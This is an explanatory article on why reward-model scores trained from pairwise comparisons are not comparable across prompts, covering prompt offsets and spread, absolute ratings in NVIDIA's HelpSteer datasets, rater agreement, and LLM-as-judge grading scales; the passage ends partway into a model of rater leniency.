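# Absolute ratings and anchored reward models: getting reward scores that can be compared across prompts

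## What comparisons leave undetermined, and what an equal score could mean

A reward model scores a language model's responses. It takes a prompt x (a question, an instruction, or a conversation up to the user's latest message) and a response y, and returns a number r(x, y) that should be higher the better the response is. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that makes a language model more likely to write responses that people judge to be good. RLHF produces far more responses than people could read, so developers train a reward model on a smaller set of human judgments and use it to score the responses. They also use reward models to pick the best of several drafts, filter training data, withhold weak answers from users, and compare language models.

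The human judgments come in two main kinds. In a comparison, a person reads two responses, normally to the same prompt, and picks the better one. In a rating, a person reads one response and scores it on a fixed scale, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. A good/bad label, such as correct or incorrect, is a rating with two grades.

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so they can rank the responses to one prompt, but a score of 2.0 on one prompt may not mean the same quality as a score of 2.0 on another. Developers can instead fit scores to human ratings or good/bad labels, or they can keep the comparisons and add an anchor, which is outside information that sets the zero point of the scale. How well these methods work depends on what an equal score should mean, which isn't obvious.

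### The Bradley–Terry loss and its free offset

The usual way of turning comparisons into scores goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, derives the training objective from it. Suppose that each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), turns the rule into

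$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the logistic function. To build a reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, and adjust the weights until the observed preferences become as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, this amounts to minimising

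$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, 0.05 if it scores three points above, and 1.31 if it scores one point below.

Now add to every score of a prompt an amount c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all responses to one prompt. Call it the prompt offset, and write r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

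$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = \big[r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big]$$
$$= r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

The loss depends only on this difference, so it is the same for every choice of c. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, a protocol for testing how well reward models select responses across prompts, that the same holds for within-prompt accuracy, the share of same-prompt pairs that a model puts in the order people prefer. Common benchmarks such as RewardBench measure this accuracy. Two reward models with very different offsets can therefore have the same training loss and the same benchmark score.

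Bradley–Terry scores are determined only up to an added constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant in the usual way, by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero. One such constraint is enough when the comparisons link every item to every other, directly or through a chain, as they do on a chatbot leaderboard. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a leaderboard with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, each item is a response to a particular prompt, and it is typically compared only once, with another response to the same prompt. No comparison links responses to different prompts, so each prompt has its own free constant.

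In practice, a neural network produces all its scores from one set of weights rather than storing a separate constant for each prompt. Each prompt's offset therefore depends on the network's initial weights and on how it generalises across prompts. These offsets may carry information about quality, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find that they often do, but the loss does not depend on them.

In a small example, prompt A has two responses with scores 2.0 and 1.0, and prompt B has two with scores 0.5 and −0.5. A developer wants to keep the best two of the four responses. Then someone adds 3 to both of prompt B's scores.

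| | Scores on A | Scores on B | Chance that people prefer the higher-scored response | Top two of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 on A, 0.73 on B | both from A |
| B shifted by 3 | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.5, 2.5 | 0.73 on A, 0.73 on B | both from B |

No comparison between two answers to A, or between two answers to B, can show which row is right, yet the developer keeps an entirely different set of responses under each row. Pooled selection keeps the highest-scored responses from a pool that spans many prompts, so it depends on how scores compare across prompts, which the training did not determine.

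### Spread, the other thing that must match

Even if the offsets were right, scores could still differ between prompts in their spread, meaning the size of the score gap that corresponds to a given difference in quality. A general distortion of offset and spread is r′(x, y) = a(x) · r(x, y) + c(x), where a(x) > 0 sets the spread and c(x) sets the offset.

The Bradley–Terry loss fixes a(x), since doubling a score gap changes the predicted preference, but the unit it sets depends on how much annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the loss. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. In the more general form, the probability of preferring the first item is σ((μ₁ −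 μ₂)/b), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the items' qualities and b measures the noise. The usual model absorbs b into the scores, so a score gap is the quality gap divided by the amount of disagreement among annotators.

If annotators disagree more on some prompts than on others, equal gaps in quality get unequal gaps in score. For example, suppose an arithmetic question has two answers that are two grades apart on some rubric, and 99 in 100 annotators prefer the better one. The fitted gap is log(99/1), about 4.6. If a request for a poem also has two answers two grades apart, but only 73 in 100 annotators prefer the better one because tastes vary, the fitted gap is log(73/27), about 1.0. A gain in poetry then counts for less than a quarter as much as an equal gain in arithmetic, although nobody chose that weighting.

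The model could learn how noisy the judgments on each response are, which would account for the poem, but comparisons would then no longer determine the unit of reward. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response has its own mean reward and standard deviation. The predicted preferences stay the same if one adds a constant to all the mean rewards, or multiplies all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore leave the scale undetermined as well as the offset, which is undetermined even with fixed noise. The paper's method needs two anchors on individual responses to determine both.

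### Which decisions depend on them

Many uses of a reward model don't require scores to have the same offset or spread across prompts. Picking the best of n drafts for one prompt requires only their order, as does building training pairs from the best and worst responses to each prompt. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model need only recover the true reward up to some increasing transformation, since it is used to identify good responses. This is plainly right for best-of-n, but for pooled selection it depends on whether the transformation is the same for every prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that applying a single increasing function to every score in the pool changes no selection. However, same-prompt comparisons cannot rule out a different increasing function for each prompt, which can change every selection.

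In the table below, the entries on offsets come from *Poolwise*, except in the row on reinforcement learning. The entries on spread follow from the same reasoning.

| Decision | If prompt offsets change | If prompt spreads change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the responses to one prompt, or keep the best of n | no effect | no effect |
| Compare two language models' mean scores on identical prompts | cancels | re-weights the prompts |
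| Compare mean scores on different sets of prompts | changes the result | changes the result |
| Keep the top fraction of a dataset | changes the kept set | changes the kept set |
| Accept everything above one threshold | changes what passes | changes what passes |
| Optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning | cancels | re-weights the prompts |

Even when two language models are compared on identical prompts, the result can depend on how scores are scaled on each prompt. If model P scores 1.0 above model Q on one prompt and 0.6 below it on another, P leads by 0.2 on average. Adding a constant to all scores on the second prompt leaves the lead at 0.2, but doubling the spread of scores on that prompt puts P behind by 0.1.

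Reinforcement learning behaves in the same way. A common objective rewards a language model for high scores and penalises it, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution of this problem. The ideal model picks response y to prompt x with probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(R(y, x)/β), divided by a sum Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding an offset c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the offset cancels. Multiplying the reward by a factor a(x) does change the solution, because it has the same effect as replacing β by β/a(x), which loosens or tightens the penalty prompt by prompt.

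Matrenok and colleagues use this on purpose. They want a model that succeeds at least once in k attempts, and they show that ordinary training reaches that goal if one multiplies a pass/fail reward by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the ideal model's success rate on the prompt. With k = 4 the multiplier is about 2.9 where the model succeeds one time in ten and 0.004 where it succeeds nine times in ten, a ratio of more than 700. Variation in spread is therefore a strong lever on what a language model learns, and a reward model whose spread varies by accident pulls it blindly. (The cancellation of offsets is a fact about the ideal solution. A training run approaches it through noisy steps, and uncorrected offsets can add to the noise.)

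Thresholds require comparable scores more directly. In *WildReward*, which presents a reward model that learns from chatbot users' reactions, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) call for absolute scores that are comparable across queries, so that a single cut-off can remove unacceptable responses to any query. They say such scores also make reinforcement learning steadier.

### Three things an equal score could mean

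Matching offsets and spreads presupposes something to match them to. There are at least three candidates.

The score could be an expected rating, meaning the average grade that raters would give the response if they all applied one written rubric. Equal scores then mean equal average grades. The score could also be the response's acceptability, meaning the probability that a judge would pass it. For tasks with a right answer, this becomes the probability that the response is correct. The outcome reward models that Lambert describes predict this probability, and they learn from solutions marked right or wrong, not from pairs of responses. Or the score could measure how close the response is to the best possible answer for that prompt, so that equal scores mean equal room for improvement.

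Nobody can observe the best possible answer, so in practice we need a substitute for measuring how close a response comes to it. Matrenok and colleagues replace a response's reward with its win rate, the fraction of a reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. A win rate of 0.9 has a clear meaning on every prompt, but only relative to the reference model's answers. If the reference model almost always fails on a prompt, a wrong answer that is slightly less bad than the others can earn 0.9.

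Two invented cases show how the three meanings differ. In the first, a user asks an easy question, the capital of Australia, and the response names Canberra only after four paragraphs of unrequested history. Every rater gives it 2 out of 4. In the second, a user makes an impossible request, a certain share's exact closing price next Friday. The response explains that nobody can know and gives the share's price range over the past year. Half the raters give it 4 because no honest reply could do more, and the other half give it 0 because the user still has no price. In both cases, a grade of 2 or more counts as acceptable.

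| Meaning of the score | Padded answer to the easy question | Honest reply to the impossible request |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating, 0 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptability | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Closeness to the best possible answer | well short: one line would have earned a 4 | nothing better exists |

The two responses have equal expected ratings, but the padded answer scores far higher on acceptability and far lower on closeness to the best. Expected rating may be enough for a developer filtering a dataset for average quality. A developer who is deciding which responses reach users, and who minds a failure more than a mediocre success, would prefer acceptability. Closeness to the best is useful for deciding whether to let the language model try again, since a second attempt could improve the padded answer but not the other response.

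The conflict also occurs with real users. Peng and colleagues found users reacting badly when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. They regarded such reactions as unjustified and had another language model find and correct them. This may well be right, but it means that for refusals, the label no longer measures user satisfaction and instead measures something closer to whether the chatbot handled the request correctly.

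A response's closeness to the best is its expected rating minus the highest rating that any answer to its prompt could get. The amount subtracted is the same for every response to a prompt, so the two kinds of score differ only by a prompt offset, and which offsets are correct depends on which kind is intended. If scores are meant to be expected ratings, a prompt that invites good answers should have higher scores as a group, and some of the variation in scores should lie between prompts (the fraction that does is the between-prompt share). If scores are meant to measure closeness to the best, most of that group difference is an error to remove. A claim that a method's scores are comparable can therefore be checked only after the intended meaning is stated.

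### Whether ratings can be averaged at all

Expected rating looks like the simplest of the three, but it assumes that ratings form an interval scale, where the distances between grades mean something. The step from 1 to 2 then equals the step from 3 to 4, as on a thermometer. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the grades means anything, as with first, second and third place in a race. Applying any increasing function to ordinal grades therefore loses nothing, while an interval scale allows only a change of zero or unit. Averages make sense on an interval scale, but on an ordinal scale they depend on the arbitrary numbers attached to the grades.

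The two responses in the table both score 2, but they are equally good only if the value of a grade of 2 is halfway between those of 0 and 4. If raters regard 0 as a disaster and everything from 2 upwards as roughly fine, a response that always gets a 2 is worth much more than one that is equally likely to get a 4 or a 0. The tie then results only from how the grades were numbered.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, make this objection to the standard evaluation of text generators, in which annotators rate samples on a Likert scale (usually 1 to 5) and researchers rank the systems by average rating. They treat each system as a lottery over texts, in the economist's sense. If an annotator's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the annotator prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This theorem justifies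 averaging utilities, where the distances between values matter, but not averaging ranks. Averaging Likert grades therefore assumes that annotators see the grades as evenly spaced, which researchers cannot verify. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales made this assumption and only one gave a reason for it. Rescaling each annotator's grades to a common mean and variance does not help if the steps between grades were unequal to begin with.

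Ratings can mislead even when the grades are evenly spaced, because an annotator must round. Suppose an annotator feels a utility between 0 and 5 and reports it rounded up to a whole grade. System X always produces texts of utility 2.9, which become 3s. System Y produces texts of utility 2.1 and 3.1 in equal number, which become 3s and 4s. The annotator prefers X, with an average utility of 2.9 against 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that a reversal occurs whenever the true difference is smaller than the difference in average rounding error. Rounding error never exceeds one grade, so a reversal can occur only between systems less than a grade apart. They add that such small gaps are common, since new systems tend to be small improvements on old ones.

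Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remaining objections concern averaging across annotators and rare disasters. On the same 0 to 100 scale, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100, so the average of their ratings means little. Craig Boutilier proved in 2003 that ratings can be averaged across people if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives these the same two values. A translation task can meet this condition by showing annotators a correct and an incorrect reference. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky hold that the condition cannot be met for stories or chat replies, because good answers differ too much from one another. They also note that the axioms fail when a single kind of output, such as offensive text, makes a whole system unusable, because no number of good texts makes up for it.

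In an experiment testing how much this matters in practice, 90 crowdworkers judged stories by human writers and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3, with five prompts per worker. A sound method was expected to find five results, listed in advance: each model size beats the next smaller one, humans beat the smallest, and humans and the largest are level. Average ratings on a 5-point scale recovered two of the five, while asking workers directly how likely it was that one system was the better writer recovered all five. This evidence is weaker than the theory, because the list of expected results is an assumption and average ratings contradicted it only once, when they put the largest model ahead of the human writers at the loosest of the three significance levels reported. The other two failures were comparisons between GPT-3 sizes, where the average ratings pointed the expected way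 but the differences weren't significant. In that experiment, averaging reduced sensitivity more than it reversed conclusions. Asking directly about systems doesn't help reward modelling, since it yields a judgment about two systems and no score for a single response.

The objection affects some reward scores more than others. It applies fully to an expected rating, which is an average over raters. Peng and colleagues fit an ordinal model, which predicts for each of their four grades of user feedback the probability that a response lies above it, and they say that this avoids assuming equal steps. However, their final score adds up those probabilities with equal weight, so it equals the expected grade, numbered 1 to 4, and assumes equal steps after all. An acceptability score avoids the spacing problem because "at least a 2" refers only to the order of the grades, though raters must still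 agree on where 2 begins. Pooled selection and a single threshold also need only a common order across prompts, whereas averaging over raters or prompts requires knowing the distances between grades.

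## Collecting absolute ratings

Developers who want a reward model's scores to mean expected ratings first have to collect ratings, and the model will learn the raters' habits. If raters give a 3 on one prompt for work that would earn a 2 on another, the model learns that inconsistency. Much of the public evidence on these habits comes from a series of datasets by NVIDIA, which published the ratings along with its instructions to raters.

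### What the grades mean and who gave them

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 10,459 prompts. The data vendor Scale AI wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many included a text to summarise, rewrite or search. One 43-billion-parameter language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 raters in the United States graded the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One rater graded each response. Raters first had to show good English and take a training course that ended with 35 practice ratings. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained, or about three and a half per prompt.

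The guidelines define every grade in words. For helpfulness they come to this:

| Grade | Helpfulness of the response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Useless: it misses the essence of what the user wanted |
| 1 | Mostly misses what the user wanted, but is usable in a small way |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some respect |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, with some room for improvement |
| 4 | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request |

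Every grade's definition refers to what the user wanted, so the scale doesn't settle hard cases. Its wording could justify either a 2 or a 4 for the honest reply about next Friday's share price in the previous section.

Two other attributes, complexity and verbosity, differ in whether their reference point depends on the prompt. Raters grade complexity on a fixed scale, from 0 for language a child can follow to 4 for text only an expert could have written. They judge verbosity against what the user expects, so two responses of the same length can get different grades on different prompts.

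*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes and most of the guidelines but changed the prompts, responses and rating procedure. Over 95 percent of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. A language model graded how complex each prompt was, and the researchers drew the same number from each level but twice as many from the highest. Each prompt got two responses from different sources, which could be NVIDIA models with between 8 billion and 340 billion parameters, an outside model, or human writers. At least three of about 1,000 raters graded each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two grades on helpfulness.

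Several raters per response make it possible to measure agreement. Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 in the first round of collection. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified edge cases, dropped the work of unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings of each response. It reached 0.791 after they removed the roughly 10 percent of samples on which those three ratings differed by more than two grades. The dataset excludes about half of all the ratings collected.

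HelpSteer had only one rater per response, so agreement between its raters can't be measured. They worked from much the same guidelines, though, so the 0.465 is probably the best guide to how well they would have agreed. An outside reference point didn't guarantee agreement either. Final kappa was only 0.43 for complexity, compared with 0.55 for verbosity, though kappa tends to be low when most responses get similar grades, as they did on both attributes.

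Part of the rise in kappa is automatic, because dropping the outlying ratings of each response makes the rest agree better. This filtering also changes what the label means. Suppose again that half of all raters would give the honest reply about the share price a 4 and the other half a 0, for an expected rating of 2. HelpSteer2 collects three ratings, and two more if the first three disagree. At least three ratings will then be identical, so the three closest are all 4s or all 0s. The released label is the rounded average of those three, which is 4 or 0 with equal chance and never 2. On prompts that divide raters, the label is therefore closer to a majority vote than to an expected rating, and the kappa computed on those three ratings is perfect.

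*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to preserve disagreement. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. They graded responses on a 100-point scale, with no guidelines about what makes a response good, and many of the prompts concerned contested values. A finer scale records smaller differences in one person's opinion, but without shared definitions there is little reason to think two people mean the same thing by a 70. The researchers linked each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the rater, so others can estimate how each person uses the scale.

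### One response at a time, or side by side

In HelpSteer2, the same rater graded both responses to a prompt, one after the other. Wang and colleagues say this gives better-calibrated scores, because if response A is much better than response B, its helpfulness grade should be much higher. They add that it discourages careless work and makes quality checks easier.

These are good reasons if the aim is to measure the gap between the two responses, but the grades may not show how good each response is. A rater who sees both responses can use the grades to record the difference between them. If both are poor but one is clearly better, the rater may give them a 3 and a 1, the same grades that an excellent and a mediocre response would get on a different prompt. The grades then hold little more information than a comparison would, although they look absolute.

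It is less clear whether HelpSteer's raters saw responses one at a time. Wang and colleagues say that raters graded each response independently of the others, and that this saves work because four responses need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons. But in the guidelines, raters were told to expect a prompt with "a variable number of outputs", and the five worked examples each showed two or three graded responses to one prompt. In one example, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light. A response that copies the first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, and two proper summaries each get 4.

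The HelpSteer2 paper doesn't make clear whether HelpSteer's raters saw all the responses to a prompt together. The researchers cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce the mental load on raters, which suggests that the earlier raters saw all four together. But they also list grading a prompt's responses one after another as an improvement on HelpSteer, which suggests that the earlier raters didn't usually do so. We can conclude only that HelpSteer's raters were supposed to judge each response on its own merits, and that some may have been able to see the other responses as they did.

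### How much ratings vary from prompt to prompt

If raters use the scale relative to each prompt, average grades will hardly differ between prompts. The between-prompt share, the fraction of the variation that lies between prompts, measures this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it as an intraclass correlation, which in its standard form is

$$\text{share} = \frac{B - W}{B + (k-1)W},$$

where k is the number of responses per prompt, B is k times the variance of the prompts' average ratings, and W is the average variance of the ratings within a prompt. Subtracting W corrects for luck, since prompt averages would differ somewhat even if someone dealt out the grades at random.

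The table below arranges the same eight grades over four prompts in three ways.

| How the grades fall | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | B | W | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the prompt | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| They are unrelated to the prompt | 4, 3 | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.04 |
| They are relative to the prompt | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 | 5 | −1 |

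With two responses per prompt, the share measures how well the grade of one response predicts the grade of the other. In the top row, a high grade goes with another high grade. In the middle row, one grade barely predicts the other, although the prompt averages still range from 0.5 to 3.5. In the bottom row, every prompt gets one good grade and one bad one, so a high grade predicts a low one and the share is negative.

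Modrzejewski and Radzikowski computed the share for the helpfulness ratings in both datasets:

| Ratings | Prompts | Between-prompt share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, training set | 7,485 | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| HelpSteer, validation set | 378 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| HelpSteer2, training set | 10,160 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| HelpSteer2, validation set | 519 | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.10 |

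About a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts, compared with almost none in HelpSteer2. Random error by raters doesn't explain the gap. It lowers the between-prompt share by adding variation within prompts, and it should affect HelpSteer more, because HelpSteer has one rater per response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted for this error by dividing the share by an estimate of the ratings' reliability, which they had to borrow from HelpSteer2's raters. The HelpSteer2 share stays at 0.02, and the HelpSteer validation share rises to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the estimate.

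One possible explanation is the source of the responses. HelpSteer2 drew on many models of very different strength, which widens the variation within a prompt. But the variation between prompts must also have shrunk. The standard deviation of the helpfulness grades is 0.98 in HelpSteer and 1.27 in HelpSteer2, so the variances are about 0.96 and 1.61. Variation between prompts makes up about a quarter of the first, or 0.23, and 2 percent of the second, or 0.03. If it had stayed at 0.23, its share in HelpSteer2 would be about 14 percent. The change of models could also have caused the shrinkage, because four responses from one model share that model's weakness on a given prompt, while two responses from different models share less.

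Another is the raters. If one HelpSteer rater graded all four responses to a prompt, a lenient rater would have raised all four scores, and the prompt would look like one that tends to get good responses. Leniency would then account for some of the 0.24, and the adjustment for rater error would move the figure in the wrong direction, because it assumes that errors on different responses are independent. HelpSteer2 averages three raters, which reduces the effect of any one rater's leniency.

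The remaining candidate is side-by-side grading, and one detail of HelpSteer2 fits it. The researchers chose prompts across the whole range of complexity, and one would expect harder prompts to get worse responses. But the helpfulness grades correlate at only −0.08 with prompt length and −0.05 with the number of turns in the conversation. This is weak evidence, because length and turns are crude measures of difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski conclude that the data are not enough to separate the effects of the response source, the rater population and the rating protocol. Separating them would require two sets of ratings of the same responses from similar raters, one set graded singly and the other side by side.

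HelpSteer2 claims that under a model trained on its ratings, unlike one trained on comparisons, a response with reward 4 on one prompt is better than a response with reward 2 on another. That holds only if the raters' own 4s and 2s were comparable across prompts. A share near zero doesn't refute the claim, because perfectly comparable ratings would also give a share near zero if responses to hard prompts were on average as good as responses to easy ones. But it does mean that the ratings themselves don't support the claim.

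### Ratings against comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2's raters also compared responses, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons four months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After grading both responses, each rater chose one of seven options. Six were for choosing the better response and marking it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers left out a tie option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Again they kept the three closest judgments per pair and averaged them. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw comparisons, about the same as for the first round of ratings, and 0.878 after filtering.

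Ratings and comparisons largely match, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness grades. But when two responses had the same grade, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of pairs. A five-grade scale rounds off differences that raters can see, as expected from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument about rounding. Comparisons therefore give more detail than ratings about the order of two responses to the same prompt.

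The 0.90 probably overstates the agreement, because the same people gave both judgments in one sitting, and a rater who has just graded two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to then prefer the 2. Both kinds of judgment also favored the second response in a pair by a similar margin. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent, and they gave the second a higher helpfulness grade in 39.3 percent and the first in 33.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response a rater read last made a stronger impression. If the latter is true, a response's absolute grade depended partly on its place in the pair.

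An older study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found far worse agreement between ratings and comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca wrote five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. Human raters and the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo graded single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The order implied by the grades disagreed with the comparisons in 58 percent of pairs for the humans and 59.4 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give about 67 percent disagreement.

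In HelpSteer2-Preference, grades and preferences disagree in only about 21 percent of pairs, compared with the 58 percent that Bansal and colleagues found. Raters gave equal grades in about 27 percent of pairs, and 45.5 percent of those, or 12 percent of all pairs, still show a preference. In another 7.4 percent of pairs, the grades differ but the averaged comparison is a tie. Reversals are rare, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count 121 among 6,667 training pairs, or 1.8 percent.

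Several differences in method could account for the gap. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons separately, and their raters used the top of the scale heavily. About 80 percent of the responses got more than 4 out of 7, and the human raters gave many a 7, which produces ties that a comparison then breaks. The comparisons were also noisy, with a fourth rater matching the majority of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, even with half credit when just one side had answered "equal". The pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed also tended to be close in quality. So the 58 percent reflects both a real difference between the two formats and ordinary noise, and it is best read as an upper end.

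Some differences were real, though. Raters sometimes gave higher grades to denser responses but favoured accuracy when they compared two responses directly. The format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several drafts. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons gained 11.2 points in win rate over Alpaca and the model trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively.

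The seventh option in HelpSteer2-Preference is "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless. It is the only option that records an absolute level of quality. A rater who chooses it judges both responses to be below a minimum standard of usability, which could in principle be the same on every prompt. But Wang and colleagues coded the option as −100 and left those judgments out of the data, so reward models trained on the comparisons don't learn from them.

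The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains comparisons but no ratings, with the same seven options and three to five raters per pair. It has 40,476 pairs, including programming, science and 13 languages other than English, and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. The researchers removed any pair if at least one rater had called both responses invalid. They had little reason to keep paying for ratings after HelpSteer2-Preference, where the best reward model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. But RewardBench measures accuracy within prompts, so it could not have shown any advantage of ratings across prompts.

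Ratings of preference strength can also vary between vendors. In HelpSteer3, raters hired through Scale AI most often called one response simply "better". Raters hired through Translated, who judged the pairs in other languages, gave more hedged answers, and their averaged preferences peaked near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the responses closer in quality. If the vendors caused the difference, a reward model that learns from preference strengths will have a wider spread of scores on Scale AI's prompts than on Translated's.

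### Ratings from language models

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to grade responses. The grading scale they choose affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models grade 150 items, drawn equally from six existing benchmarks. Each item was graded on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation between the students' average score and the models' average score for each item. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the models score everything a little higher than the students do.

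| What the raters judged (benchmark) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
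| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0 to 5 scale, which has the highest overall agreement. Its advantage is small, and with 25 items per benchmark, the order of the scales within any one row could easily change. The kind of task matters far more than the scale. On open-ended questions, the closest here to ordinary chatbot use, agreement is near 0.5 on every scale. Overall agreement is higher mainly because half of the items come from tasks with clear criteria.

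Li and colleagues also checked whether each model rated the same item consistently on the three scales, after rescaling all scores to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, the agreement was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for open-ended questions, where the smallest model, Mistral 7B, reached only 0.479. So dividing a score out of 100 by 20 doesn't produce the score the model would have given out of 5, and ratings on different scales need to be checked before they are combined in one training set. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

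Models also tend to give grades near the top of the scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate the helpfulness of HelpSteer2's validation responses from 1 to 5. The most probable grade was 5 for 55 percent of responses with Qwen3-8B, 69 percent with Llama-3.1-70B and 77 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. The average human grade for HelpSteer2 responses is 2.87 on a 0 to 4 scale, which is equivalent to 3.87 on this one. A developer couldn't use these model grades alone to select the best 30 percent of responses, because more than half are tied at 5.

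The usual remedy is to average the five grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. A response with a 70 percent chance of a 5 and a 30 percent chance of a 4 then scores 4.7. This breaks the ties, but the scores stay bunched, with medians between 4.62 and 4.89. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead asked for each grade ten times and averaged the answers, but 27 and 36 percent of same-prompt pairs, respectively, remained tied.

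The method for turning the model's answer into a number also affects how much the scores seem to vary between prompts. For Llama-3.1-70B on HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share is 0.32 with the weighted average, 0.38 with the log-odds of a 5, and 0.46 with only the rank order of the scores.

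## Separating a rater's use of the scale from the quality of the response

Some raters are generous, some are strict, and some rarely use the ends of the scale. Statisticians and survey researchers have developed several corrections for these habits, but whether a correction works depends mainly on which raters graded which responses.

### A model of one rating

A simple model treats a rating as leniency, plus spread times quality, plus noise:

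$$s_{ji} = a_j + b_j\,(q_i - 2) + e_{ji}.$$

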